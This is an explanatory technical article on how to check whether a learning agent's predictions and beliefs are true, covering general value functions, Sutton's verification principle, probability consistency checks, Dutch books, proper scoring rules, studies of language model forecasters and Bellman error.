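# Checking whether a learning agent's knowledge is true: internal consistency, agreement with an oracle and agreement with data

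## What would make an agent's learned knowledge true?

Checking a learning agent's knowledge means finding out whether the predictions and beliefs it has learned are true. An *agent* here is a system that receives observations, takes actions and learns from what follows, such as a robot that gets better at avoiding table legs or a program that improves at backgammon by playing it. An *observation* is the input an agent receives at a given moment, such as camera pixels or the state of a touch sensor. In *Investigating Experience*, a master's thesis from the University of Alberta, Koop (2008) uses *experience* to mean the running sequence of an agent's observations and actions.

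A *prediction* is a claim about what the agent will observe, usually on the condition that it behaves in a particular way. A *degree of belief* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the agent expects something. Learned knowledge, as the term is used here, includes both, whether the agent states them in its outputs or holds them in its internal values, and some of it may be false. A learning agent usually stores what it has learned as a great many adjusted numbers, not as a list of facts that a programmer typed in and can reread, so someone has to work out what the numbers represent before checking whether they are right.

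### Knowledge as prediction

One line of research tries to put learned knowledge in a form that can be checked. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, describe *predictive knowledge*, a branch of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from the consequences of their actions) in which an agent describes its world through many predictions about what follows from its behaviour. The approach is attractive because an agent can test a prediction by acting and observing what follows. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, restates the belief "my keys are in my pocket" as "if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys". He proposes that all knowledge reduces to predictions of this sort about one's own sensations and actions, which he admits is a very strong claim.

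The usual mathematical form for such a prediction is the *general value function*, or GVF. Three choices fix the question it poses: a signal $C$ that the agent can observe, a way of behaving $\pi$, and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later signals count. Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, define the *return*, the discounted sum of the signal that actually follows moment $t$, as

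$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_{t+j}\Big)\,C_{t+k+1}$$

and the GVF as the return to expect, on average, from a state $s$ when the agent behaves according to $\pi$:

$$v(s;\pi,\gamma,C) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

For $k=0$ the product is empty and equals 1, so the very next signal counts in full.

For the question "will I touch a wall if I step forward?", the behaviour is one step forward. The signal is 1 if the touch sensor fires on that step and 0 if it does not, and the discount then drops to 0 so that nothing later counts. The return is either 1 or 0, so the GVF is the probability of touching a wall. Kearney and Oxton use a similar question, how long it will take to bump into a wall by walking on. Here the signal is 1 on every step, and the discount stays at 1 until contact, when it falls to 0. If contact comes on the third step, the return is 1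 + 1 + 1 = 3.

Ring distinguishes a question's definition, its ideal value (the expectation in the second formula) and the agent's estimate of that value. We can then call the estimate true if it equals the ideal value, and nearly true if it comes close. But the ideal value is an average over everything that could follow, and the agent sees only one of those outcomes. If the right answer to the wall question is 0.5, each step forward still yields a 1 or a 0, so no single step can show whether an estimate of 0.7 was too high.

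### How far predictions reach

Ring uses a long thought experiment to show how knowledge could be built up from a single touch sensor. He imagines a robot with a camera, a finger that senses contact, and five actions (roll forward, roll back, turn left, turn right, extend the finger), and builds up its knowledge in twelve layers. The lowest layer forecasts the touch sensor's reading if the robot extends its finger now. The next forecasts what that first forecast will be after the robot turns 30 degrees to the left, and further forecasts of this kind cover every direction around the robot. Higher layers forecast how many forward steps the robot can take until there is something to touch, and whether it can roll along for a while with something touchable at its side, which is roughly what people mean by a wall. Later layers cover rooms and doorways. Each layer above the first is built from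 earlier predictions, and all of them ultimately depend on the touch sensor's reading of 1 or 0.

At every layer, Ring asks whether the agent could verify the forecast. It can check the lowest forecast by extending the finger and looking at the sensor. It can check the forecast about turning left by turning and then either extending the finger or comparing the old forecast with its new one. Extending the finger tests the forecast against the world, while comparing forecasts tests it only against another of the agent's own beliefs, which may also be inaccurate. Much of the learning in Ring's scheme relies on such comparisons, because the agent's next forecast is part of the target for its present one. Forecasts can therefore agree with one another and still be wrong. In Ring's example, a round obstacle vanishes while the robot is facing elsewhere. As the robot turns, its forecasts keep updating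 one another smoothly with the obstacle still in them, and the robot can revise them only when its camera reaches the empty spot.

Ring wrote all the forecasts by hand and assumed a perfect learning mechanism with as much experience as it needed. The exercise supports the idea that predictions can express walls and rooms, but it doesn't show whether a real robot would learn those predictions. Ring also warns against reading "steps to the wall" as "distance to the wall", because the forecast is about this robot's future experience. A robot with different wheels would have a different correct forecast in the same corridor.

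Kearney and Oxton doubt that predictions are enough even in principle. A GVF combines all the agent's experience of a state into one expectation, so it cannot represent that the wall the robot has just hit is the same wall it hit ten steps ago. They think a model that relates many predictions to one another might be able to. If they are right, no single prediction contains the belief "this is the same wall", and testing that belief takes more than observing one return.

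### Who does the checking

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that a machine can build and maintain knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge without help. He calls this the verification principle. He reasons that if a system cannot tell whether it is working, a person has to check and repair it, so the system can never grow beyond what people can monitor and understand.

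Sutton gives two game-playing programs as examples. Deep Blue, the chess machine, verified its choice of move by searching ahead to the positions that could follow. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it scored positions with a function that humans had tuned and that it could not assess. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring function. Later in the essay, Sutton makes the same complaint about large hand-built knowledge bases such as Cyc, which can store the sentence "Birds have wings" but cannot verify it.

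Connecting a belief to the senses is not enough to meet the principle. In a note dated one day before the essay, Sutton (2001) describes a robot whose visual routines recognise doorways. If it labels something a doorway and then cannot get through, the mistake goes uncorrected unless a person steps in. Likewise, a chair has to be more than whatever sets off the robot's chair detector. A robot with a routine for trying to sit, and a measure of whether it succeeded, can test and improve its own recognition of things to sit on. Jones and Goel, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose something similar. They attach "Empirical Verification Procedures" to the concepts in an agent's knowledge so that the agent can locate its own faults.

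Sutton still held this view in 2025. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a model of the world has *ground truth*, a fact to check it against, because one can predict what will happen and then see what does. He said that large language models have none, because they learn what a person would say and don't really predict how the world will respond. Patel objected that a language model will predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton answered that if the prediction failed, the model would not be surprised and would not change.

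Both can be right because they address different questions. If a language model gives a 0.8 chance of rain tomorrow, tomorrow's weather will be evidence for or against that claim, even if the model never learns the result. Sutton objects to a system that cannot check and correct its own knowledge. The verification principle is about who maintains the knowledge, and whether the knowledge is true does not depend on who checks it.

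In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton asked what keeps a system's knowledge correct. For a language model, he said, people made sure of it after the main training and then froze the model. He wants instead a mind that is "self-consistent" and keeps itself coherent as it goes on learning. This standard differs somewhat from the one in the 2025 interview, which was to test knowledge by comparing it with the stream of experience. Beliefs can be consistent with each other without matching anything outside, as in the example of the robot with the vanished obstacle.

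### Three things to compare a belief with

The most useful way to classify checks on an agent's knowledge is by what they compare a belief with. A *consistency check* tests whether the belief and the agent's other beliefs can all be true together, which doesn't require knowing which of them are true. For instance, if exactly one of several events must happen, the probabilities the agent gives them must sum to one. A check against an *oracle* compares the belief with the answer from a source that the checker treats as right, such as the true state of a simulator, an exact solution, a proof checker, an expert or a written answer key. A check against *held-out data* compares the belief with outcomes that were recorded from the world but that the agent did not learn from.

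An oracle answers the question the checker asks, even if it is about a corridor the agent has never entered. Data are noisy outcomes of the actions somebody happened to take in the situations somebody happened to record, so if no one recorded the corridor, there is nothing to compare with. The two are easy to confuse because both come from outside the agent and people loosely call both "the truth". Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* has an example of each. Checking an answer to a competition maths problem is trivial with the answer key, whereas finding out whether a new diet is good for people would take years. Answers that people wrote count as an oracle, however large the collection, so the label "chair" that someone gave a photograph is an oracle's answer, while a robot's failed attempt to sit is data.

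Checking against an oracle also requires deciding how much information the oracle has. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which studies agents that act on long-stored memories, therefore uses two references. One receives the hidden true state and identifies which of the facts that an action depends on are stale or missing. The other, which the paper uses to judge decisions, is an exact planner restricted to the agent's information. Two situations may look identical to the agent before its first check, even if a critical fact has changed in only one of them. Any policy that uses only the agent's information must then act the same way in both, so scoring it against the hidden truth would not separate its mistakes from the effects of facts it could not have known. Similarly, a simulator with access to the map may return "wall" with certainty when the best possible answer from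 the robot's position is a probability.

Agreement with data also has limits as evidence of truth. In *OPINE-World* (2026), an agent writes its model of an environment as a program, which passes if it reproduces the reward and selected features of the next state for every transition recorded so far. A pass doesn't show that the program is right about other transitions or features. The agent also uses the recorded transitions to repair the program when a prediction fails, so they are an easier test than held-out data, which the agent hasn't learned from.

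### Reading a belief and scoring a forecast

All three checks require knowing what the agent believes. When the agent does not state its belief, researchers often use a *probe*, a small separate model trained to read the belief from the agent's internal values. An inaccurate probe can make a false belief look true or a true one look false. For example, if the agent's internal values encode a 0.7 chance of a wall and the correct probability is 0.5, a probe that outputs 0.5 would make the agent's belief look correct.

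Testing whether a reading of an agent's belief is faithful is therefore separate from testing whether the belief is true. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports a test of faithfulness for embodied agents, though its "probing" seems to mean questioning the agent rather than training a probe. The paper compared the agent's answers with its next piece of reasoning in 100 sampled cases. Where that reasoning indicated a "no", the answer agreed 96.0% of the time. This is decent evidence that the answers match what the agent goes on to think, but it doesn't show whether the agent was right. The test also assumes that the agent's written reasoning accurately records its belief.

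Comparing a probability with an outcome also requires a measure of the miss. The *Brier score* takes the probability $p_i$ that the forecast gave to each possible outcome, subtracts 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, squares the differences and adds them up:

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is that 1 or 0. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if it rains and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 if it stays dry. One score reflects luck as much as skill, so forecasters average over many. Accuracy is all that the average measures, and as Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a Good Prediction?*, point out, accuracy can be a misleading stand-in for usefulness.

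### The running example

In the example used for all the checks, an agent in a simulated building is about to step forward. It will meet exactly one of three things, which are a wall, open floor or a door. The agent states its degrees of belief directly, so no probe is needed. The simulator provides the true probabilities, given what the agent can observe from where it stands.

| On stepping forward | Agent's belief | Simulator's true probability |
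|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Open floor | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Door | 0.2 | 0.2 |

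## What can a consistency check show when nobody knows the answers?

The agent in the simulated building assigns probabilities to wall, open floor and door that add up to 1.1 instead of 1, and anyone can spot this without access to the simulator. A consistency check therefore works on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as who will win an election in 2028. It also works where people are poor judges, such as when a chess program that plays far better than they do evaluates a position.

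### Relations between beliefs

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten relations that probabilities must satisfy at any one moment. The table lists seven of them, below the rule that the agent in the building breaks. $P(B \mid A)$ means the probability of $B$ given that $A$ is true.

| Relation | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
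| Exactly one of several outcomes occurs | $P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots + P(A_n) = 1$ |
| A claim and its negation | $P(A) + P(\neg A) = 1$ |
| Paraphrase ($A'$ is $A$ in other words) | $P(A) = P(A')$ |
| Implication ($A$ cannot be true without $B$) | $P(A) \le P(B)$ |
| Conjunction | $\max(P(A)+P(B)-1,\,0) \le P(A \wedge B) \le \min(P(A), P(B))$ |
| Disjunction | $P(A \vee B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \wedge B)$ |
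| Conditional probability | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \wedge B)$ |
| Total probability | $P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A) + P(B \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$ |

If an agent gives 0.8 to "the corridor is lit" and 0.7 to "the door is open", the conjunction rule requires its probability for both to lie between 0.5 and 0.7. The total probability rule requires the agent's direct answer to a question to match the average of its answers for each possible case, weighted by the probability it gives that case.

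These relations all compare beliefs held at the same time. The Bellman error instead checks consistency across time, by comparing a prediction with the agent's own next prediction. The relations also apply to probabilities that a probe extracts from an agent's internal values, though a probe trained to satisfy them may pass only because of that training.

### What a failure proves

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, for a total of 1.3. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the agent's two errors must add up to 0.3. If the errors are equal, each is 0.15; otherwise, one is larger. So at least one of the beliefs is off by 0.15 or more, and we know this without knowing anything about the claim.

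The same reasoning applies to any number of outcomes. If the sum of $n$ probabilities differs from 1 by $d$, at least one of them is off by $d/n$ or more. For the agent in the building, that is 0.1/3, or about 0.033. This guarantee can be weak. Compared with the simulator's column, the agent's belief about the wall is off by 0.2, six times as much. The agent overrates the wall by 0.2 and underrates open floor by 0.1, so the total is off by only 0.1. If the agent had underrated open floor by 0.2, the total would have been exactly 1 and the check would have found no error.

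A failure also doesn't tell us which belief is wrong. In this case the belief about the door is exactly right.

Contradictory answers prove that an agent has at least one false belief only if two conditions hold. First, the questions as worded must have the logical relation that the checker assumes, which isn't guaranteed when a program has written the paraphrases and negations. Second, the answers must express what the agent believes, given the same information each time. An agent that answers partly at random can contradict itself when asked the same question twice.

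### Bets that the agent is sure to lose

The classic argument for coherence uses bets. A ticket pays 1 if a given event happens, and an agent treats its probability for the event as a fair price for the ticket. The agent in the building would therefore buy three tickets, on wall, open floor and door, for 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses 0.1 whatever lies ahead. If its probabilities had added up to 0.9, it would have sold the three tickets for 0.9 and paid out 1, again losing 0.1.

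A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a *Dutch book*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) writes the agent's total payoff as

$$\Pi(\theta) = \sum_{j} s_j\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{\theta \in H_j\} - q_j\big)$$

where $q_j$ is the agent's probability for event $H_j$, $s_j$ is the stake on it, and the indicator is 1 if the event happens in world $\theta$ and 0 if it doesn't. A Dutch book exists if someone can choose the stakes, positive or negative, so that $\Pi$ is below zero in every possible world. With a stake of 1 on each of the three tickets, $\Pi$ is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 throughout.

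Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, credit Bruno de Finetti with the general result that, for any finite collection of events, an agent's probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. So the search for a sure loss checks every rule in the table at once, along with any other rule that follows from probability theory.

A robot in a corridor doesn't bet. Andrews and Sarkar accept that the language models they test don't either, and treat the loss purely as a measure of incoherence. Larger stakes make any loss larger, so they cap the total stake at 1 and ask how much profit an opponent could then guarantee. The opponent's best plan against the agent in the building is to stake a third on each ticket, which guarantees a profit of 0.033.

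They also prove that this profit equals the smallest amount $x$ such that changing each belief by at most $x$ can make the whole set coherent. The true probabilities are coherent, so the agent's largest error must be at least as large as the profit. This extends the 0.15 argument to any collection of linked beliefs, but it still gives only a minimum for that error.

### The nearest coherent forecast

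Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a result about accuracy that doesn't involve bets. It applies to *proper* scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects the best score when it reports its real belief. The squared error behind the Brier score is proper. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.47 for reporting 0.65.

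Under any continuous proper scoring rule, a forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens if and only if the forecast is incoherent.

The proof can be pictured with three outcomes. Treat a forecast as a point in space whose coordinates are its three probabilities. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the flat triangle with those corners. The agent's forecast, (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), lies slightly off the triangle. Moving it to the nearest point on the triangle takes 0.033 off each number and gives about (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). This brings it closer to every point of the triangle, including all three corners. The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs, so the move lowers the score whichever outcome that is. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues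 replace squared distance with a more general measure, and the same argument works. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses later proofs that need weaker assumptions.

| | Agent's belief | Nearest coherent forecast | One third each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if there is a wall | 0.1700 | 0.1667 | 0.6667 |
| Brier score if there is open floor | 1.1700 | 1.1667 | 0.6667 |
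| Brier score if there is a door | 1.1700 | 1.1667 | 0.6667 |
| Squared distance from the true probabilities | 0.0500 | 0.0467 | 0.0467 |

The repair lowers the Brier score by 0.0033 for every outcome, as the theorem guarantees. The gain is tiny because it depends on the agent's distance from coherence, not its distance from the truth. The true probabilities also lie on the triangle, so the squared distance to them falls by the same 0.0033, from 0.05 to 0.0467. Two of the three beliefs get worse. The probability of a door drops from the correct 0.2 to 0.167, and the probability of open floor moves further below its true value of 0.3. The probability of a wall improves by enough to outweigh both.

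Someone who knew nothing about the corridor could make the forecast in the last column of the table. It passes the check perfectly, yet it is exactly as far from the true probabilities as the repaired forecast. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own tests of three-way classification. A system that answers 1/3 to every question about a class and 2/3 to every question about a complement passes all of them, though its answers give no information about the item being classified. A confident but absurd forecast can pass too, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%.

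Checking several relations together catches some strategies that answer without any knowledge. For example, answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation, paraphrase and total probability rules, but the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes then add up to 150%, when they can't exceed 100%. No set of relations can catch every such strategy, because any probability distribution satisfies them all, however badly it fits the world.

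### Finding errors in chess, forecasting and law

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests the method in three areas where correct answers are hard to obtain. One is chess, using Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The researchers changed positions in ways that shouldn't affect the rating. Rotating or reflecting the board, for instance, doesn't change the value of a position without pawns or castling. In 200,000 random positions of this type, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Swapping the two players' pieces in 400,000 positions from recorded games changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases.

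Some of the rare failures were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. Once Black had made the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Making Leela stronger by letting it search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

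The forecasting test put 1,220 variants of 380 questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule (two conditional probabilities) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

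Repeating identical questions showed that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. GPT-4 was much better at the simple checks but barely better at Bayes' rule, the most complicated check. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%. This is some evidence that a model can learn to pass one check without becoming more consistent overall.

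In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided on bail for 1,560 real suspects and for altered versions of each with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. This rate is low compared with the forecasting results, and Fluri and colleagues suspect that the model could apply a simple rule because each case had only a few features. They point out that such a rule may still be bad law even if the model applies it consistently.

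Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed its verdict. But when the researchers looked inside the model to find the fact it weighted most heavily and paraphrased that fact instead, half of the "no violation" verdicts flipped. So how consistent a model appears depends heavily on how hard someone searches for contradictions.

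### Does consistency track accuracy?

Consistency checks would help little in judging an agent's overall knowledge if consistent agents were no more accurate than inconsistent ones. Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency and accuracy are related, using 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles, all with known outcomes. They generated groups of logically related questions from these and put them to forecasters built on eight language models.

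They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market whose prices were the model's probabilities. The market adjusts its prices on a logarithmic scale, and for a claim and its negation the profit works out as

$$V = -2\log\Big(\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(\neg A))} + \sqrt{(1-P(A))\,P(\neg A)}\Big)$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold chosen for a failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of nearly 0.06, although their sum is also 0.1 away from 1. The second pair scores worse because a small gap near 0 or 1 can be the difference between "rare" and "practically impossible".

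Averaged over all ten checks, this profit had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations varied widely between checks. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional probability check, but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. On the news questions, the models that were more consistent about negation tended to be less accurate.

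These correlations need a baseline, because more capable models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues therefore compared the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. So the ten checks together predicted forecasting skill somewhat better than an ordinary exam did, but not much better. The sample of forecasters was also small, and Paleka and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for later models.

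So far, models that are more consistent also seem to forecast more accurately. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, among them GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 logically linked questions, in separate sessions, for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The rankings by profit and by Brier score agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

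The stock returns date from late 2025, and the training data for several of the models extends past that point. A model that remembered an outcome would be both accurate and coherent, which could strengthen the correlation even if the model had no skill at forecasting.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether each model's inconsistent answers were also its worst ones. Each problem included a record, such as a news source's history of correct and incorrect reports, and the answer depended on something unstated, such as whether the source was careful. He asked each of seven models directly for the probability of a claim and, in separate calls, for the probabilities needed to calculate it by the total probability rule. He had generated the problems himself, so he could also calculate the exact answer.

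He measured gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The average gap between the two routes was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Simpler checks, such as whether probabilities added up to 1, found almost no inconsistencies.

Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning when no exact answer is available. A small gap is less informative. GPT-6.1 Sol's two routes differed by 0.08 on average, but its direct answers were off by 0.34. Even where the routes agreed to within 0.1, its average error was 0.25. Some of that error arose because many problems described the chances only in words such as "usually",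 which don't determine an exact number.

When the two routes disagreed by a wide margin, only a comparison with the exact answers could show which was better, and the result depended on the model. The answer assembled from pieces was closer to the truth in 64% of such cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answer was usually better for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate lasting contradictions from unstable answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, which is better evidence that its beliefs conflict.

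### Does removing the contradictions help?

The theorem of Predd and colleagues seems to imply that making a forecast coherent will make it more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using 1,587 questions that GPT-5.1 had answered with the help of web search. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each one, giving clusters of about seven, and GPT-5.1 answered those separately too. The probabilities it gave for a question and its negation should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by roughly 0.2 (the square root of the average squared gap).

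Moving each cluster to the nearest coherent set of answers, as in the corridor example, removed every violation and lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster left many violations but lowered the Brier score by 6.6%. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own answers, it also removed every violation, but the Brier score worsened by 4.0%.

The best method gave a smaller model the reasoning behind all the answers in a cluster and had it revise them, which raised accuracy by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain was only 2.7%. When the model was trained without any penalty for inconsistency, the gain was 9.7%, statistically indistinguishable from 9.3%. The improvement evidently came from the extra evidence in the reasoning, and very little came from consistency itself.

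This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the total score over every belief in the set. In an example from the same paper, a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, which can't both be right. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the true values are 0.40 and 0.30, the repair makes the first forecast wrong, although the total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.04 to 0.025. Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each cluster, so the theorem didn't guarantee that their scores would improve. The same applies to an earlier attempt by Paleka and colleagues, who repaired GPT-4o-mini's answers and kept one from each repaired group. The answers became more consistent on the relations they had repaired, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other relations or more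 accurate.

### The cost of checking everything

People were checking stored knowledge for contradictions long before language models. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, traces the first such tool to 1982, when a group at Stanford wrote a program to look for redundant, conflicting and missing rules in an expert system called ONCOCIN. He calls what these tools find anomalies, since they may be harmless or even intentional. In one of his examples, the rules imply that an enrolled teaching assistant is both staff and a student. This counts as a conflict only if an expert has declared that nobody can be both, which is false at many universities.

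Koop describes the difficulty of keeping a very large store of knowledge consistent. By the time she wrote, people had spent more than 900 person-years entering common-sense facts into Cyc. Typing errors, misclassified items and unstated context had introduced contradictions. For example, Cyc might contain the statements that Dracula is a vampire and that vampires do not exist, and whether Dracula exists then depends on whether the question is about a novel. As Cyc grows, it is more likely to contain a relevant fact to test a new one against, but it also becomes harder to keep consistent. Checking each new fact against all the others, and against everything that follows from them, had long been infeasible.

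A computer can quickly check all 499,500 pairs formed by a thousand beliefs, but a contradiction can involve any number of beliefs. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 each to wall, open floor and door. Any two of these are compatible, since the third could have a probability of zero, but all three add up to 1.5, when the total can't exceed 1. A thousand unrelated yes-or-no claims can be true or false in about $10^{301}$ combinations. Andrews and Sarkar's method has to go through every logically possible combination. With four ranges of return per day, that means 256 combinations for four days and over a million for ten.

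More connections between beliefs also give an agent more ways to contradict itself. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were logically linked, and GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent on the closely linked sets. The model was almost perfectly coherent when all 14 questions about a stock were in one prompt, but nobody can put everything an agent believes into one prompt.

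In practice, checkers test only a sample of the possible questions. Paleka and colleagues gave most of their forecasters 500 groups of questions for each relation, but gave the expensive o1-preview only 50. Fluri and colleagues got more out of limited testing by searching for failures. Their algorithm repeatedly modified chess positions to make Leela's ratings inconsistent, and it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. A single contradiction proves that an agent is wrong somewhere, but a check that finds none may have missed contradictions in questions it didn't include.

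## Can predictions agree with one another over time and still be wrong?

An agent's predictions must obey the rules of probability at any one moment, and they must also agree with its later predictions. If a robot in a corridor where nothing is random expects to reach the wall in three steps, and after one step expects to need five more, at least one of those predictions was wrong.

The general rule follows from the definition of the return. The return from now is the next signal plus the discounted return from the next moment, $G_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma\,G_{t+1}$. Averaging both sides over everything that could follow gives the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

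$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,C_{t+1} + \gamma\,v(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The *Bellman error* in a state is the left side of the equation minus the right, with the agent's own predictions substituted for $v$. The *temporal difference error*, or TD error, is the same difference calculated for a single recorded step. The Bellman error is the average TD error over all the steps that could follow from that state.

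Unlike the probability rules, this check uses a signal from the world, but how much that helps depends on the discount. When the agent in the simulated building is about to step forward, its question about the wall ends after one step. No later prediction enters the equation, so the Bellman error is the agent's entire error, its belief minus the true probability, or 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. For questions that reach far ahead, the agent mostly compares its prediction with another of its own predictions.

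### When agreement is enough

With a discount below 1 and predictions that stay within some limit, zero Bellman error in every state leaves only the true values. To see why, call the difference between a prediction and the true value the *value error*, $\Delta$. Since the true values satisfy the Bellman equation, subtracting them from both sides gives

$$\text{Bellman error}(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta(S_{t+1})]$$

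If the left side is zero everywhere and the discount is 0.9, each value error is 0.9 times the average value error one step later. The largest value error is then at most 0.9 times itself, so it must be zero. The result also holds for the values of the best possible behaviour. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) describes them as the only bounded solution of their Bellman equation.

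Discounting and the limit on the predictions are both needed. Without discounting, a robot that circles forever without reward could predict a total reward of 5 in every state and pass the consistency check, because 5 = 0 + 5. The limit rules out false predictions whose errors grow forever.

### A corridor with no reward

Suppose the agent in the building predicts its future reward with a discount of 0.9. There is no reward anywhere, so every true value is 0. The agent walks through three positions in a row and predicts 9 at the first, 10 at the second and 11.1 at the third.

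| Recorded step | Prediction now | Reward + 0.9 × next prediction | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second position | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| Second to third position | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 11.1 = 10 | 0 |

(The last prediction is 11.1 after rounding.) The agent passes the consistency check at every recorded step, but all three predictions are wrong. Nobody recorded what follows the third position, so no data constrain the prediction there, and the other two predictions depend on it.

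One more step could reveal the mistake. If the recorded walk ended at the third position without reward, the error there would be 11.1. If the corridor continued, the agent would need to predict 12.3 at the next position to stay consistent, and by the fiftieth step its prediction would have to exceed 1,700. A checker who knows that the reward at each step is at most 1 could reject the predictions immediately, because the return could then never exceed 10. But predictions of 0.9, 1 and 1.11 would pass that test even though they are also false.

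A prediction can also be correct when the Bellman error is nonzero. For example, if the agent correctly predicts 0 at one position and wrongly predicts 10 at the next, the step between them has a Bellman error of −9.

### The Bellman error as a measure of accuracy

Researchers had long used the Bellman error as a stand-in for accuracy because they can rarely observe the value error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that it is a poor substitute, partly because of missing data. They proved that if a dataset lacks even one situation that the agent's behaviour could lead to from the recorded ones, some set of predictions has zero Bellman error throughout the data and is still wrong.

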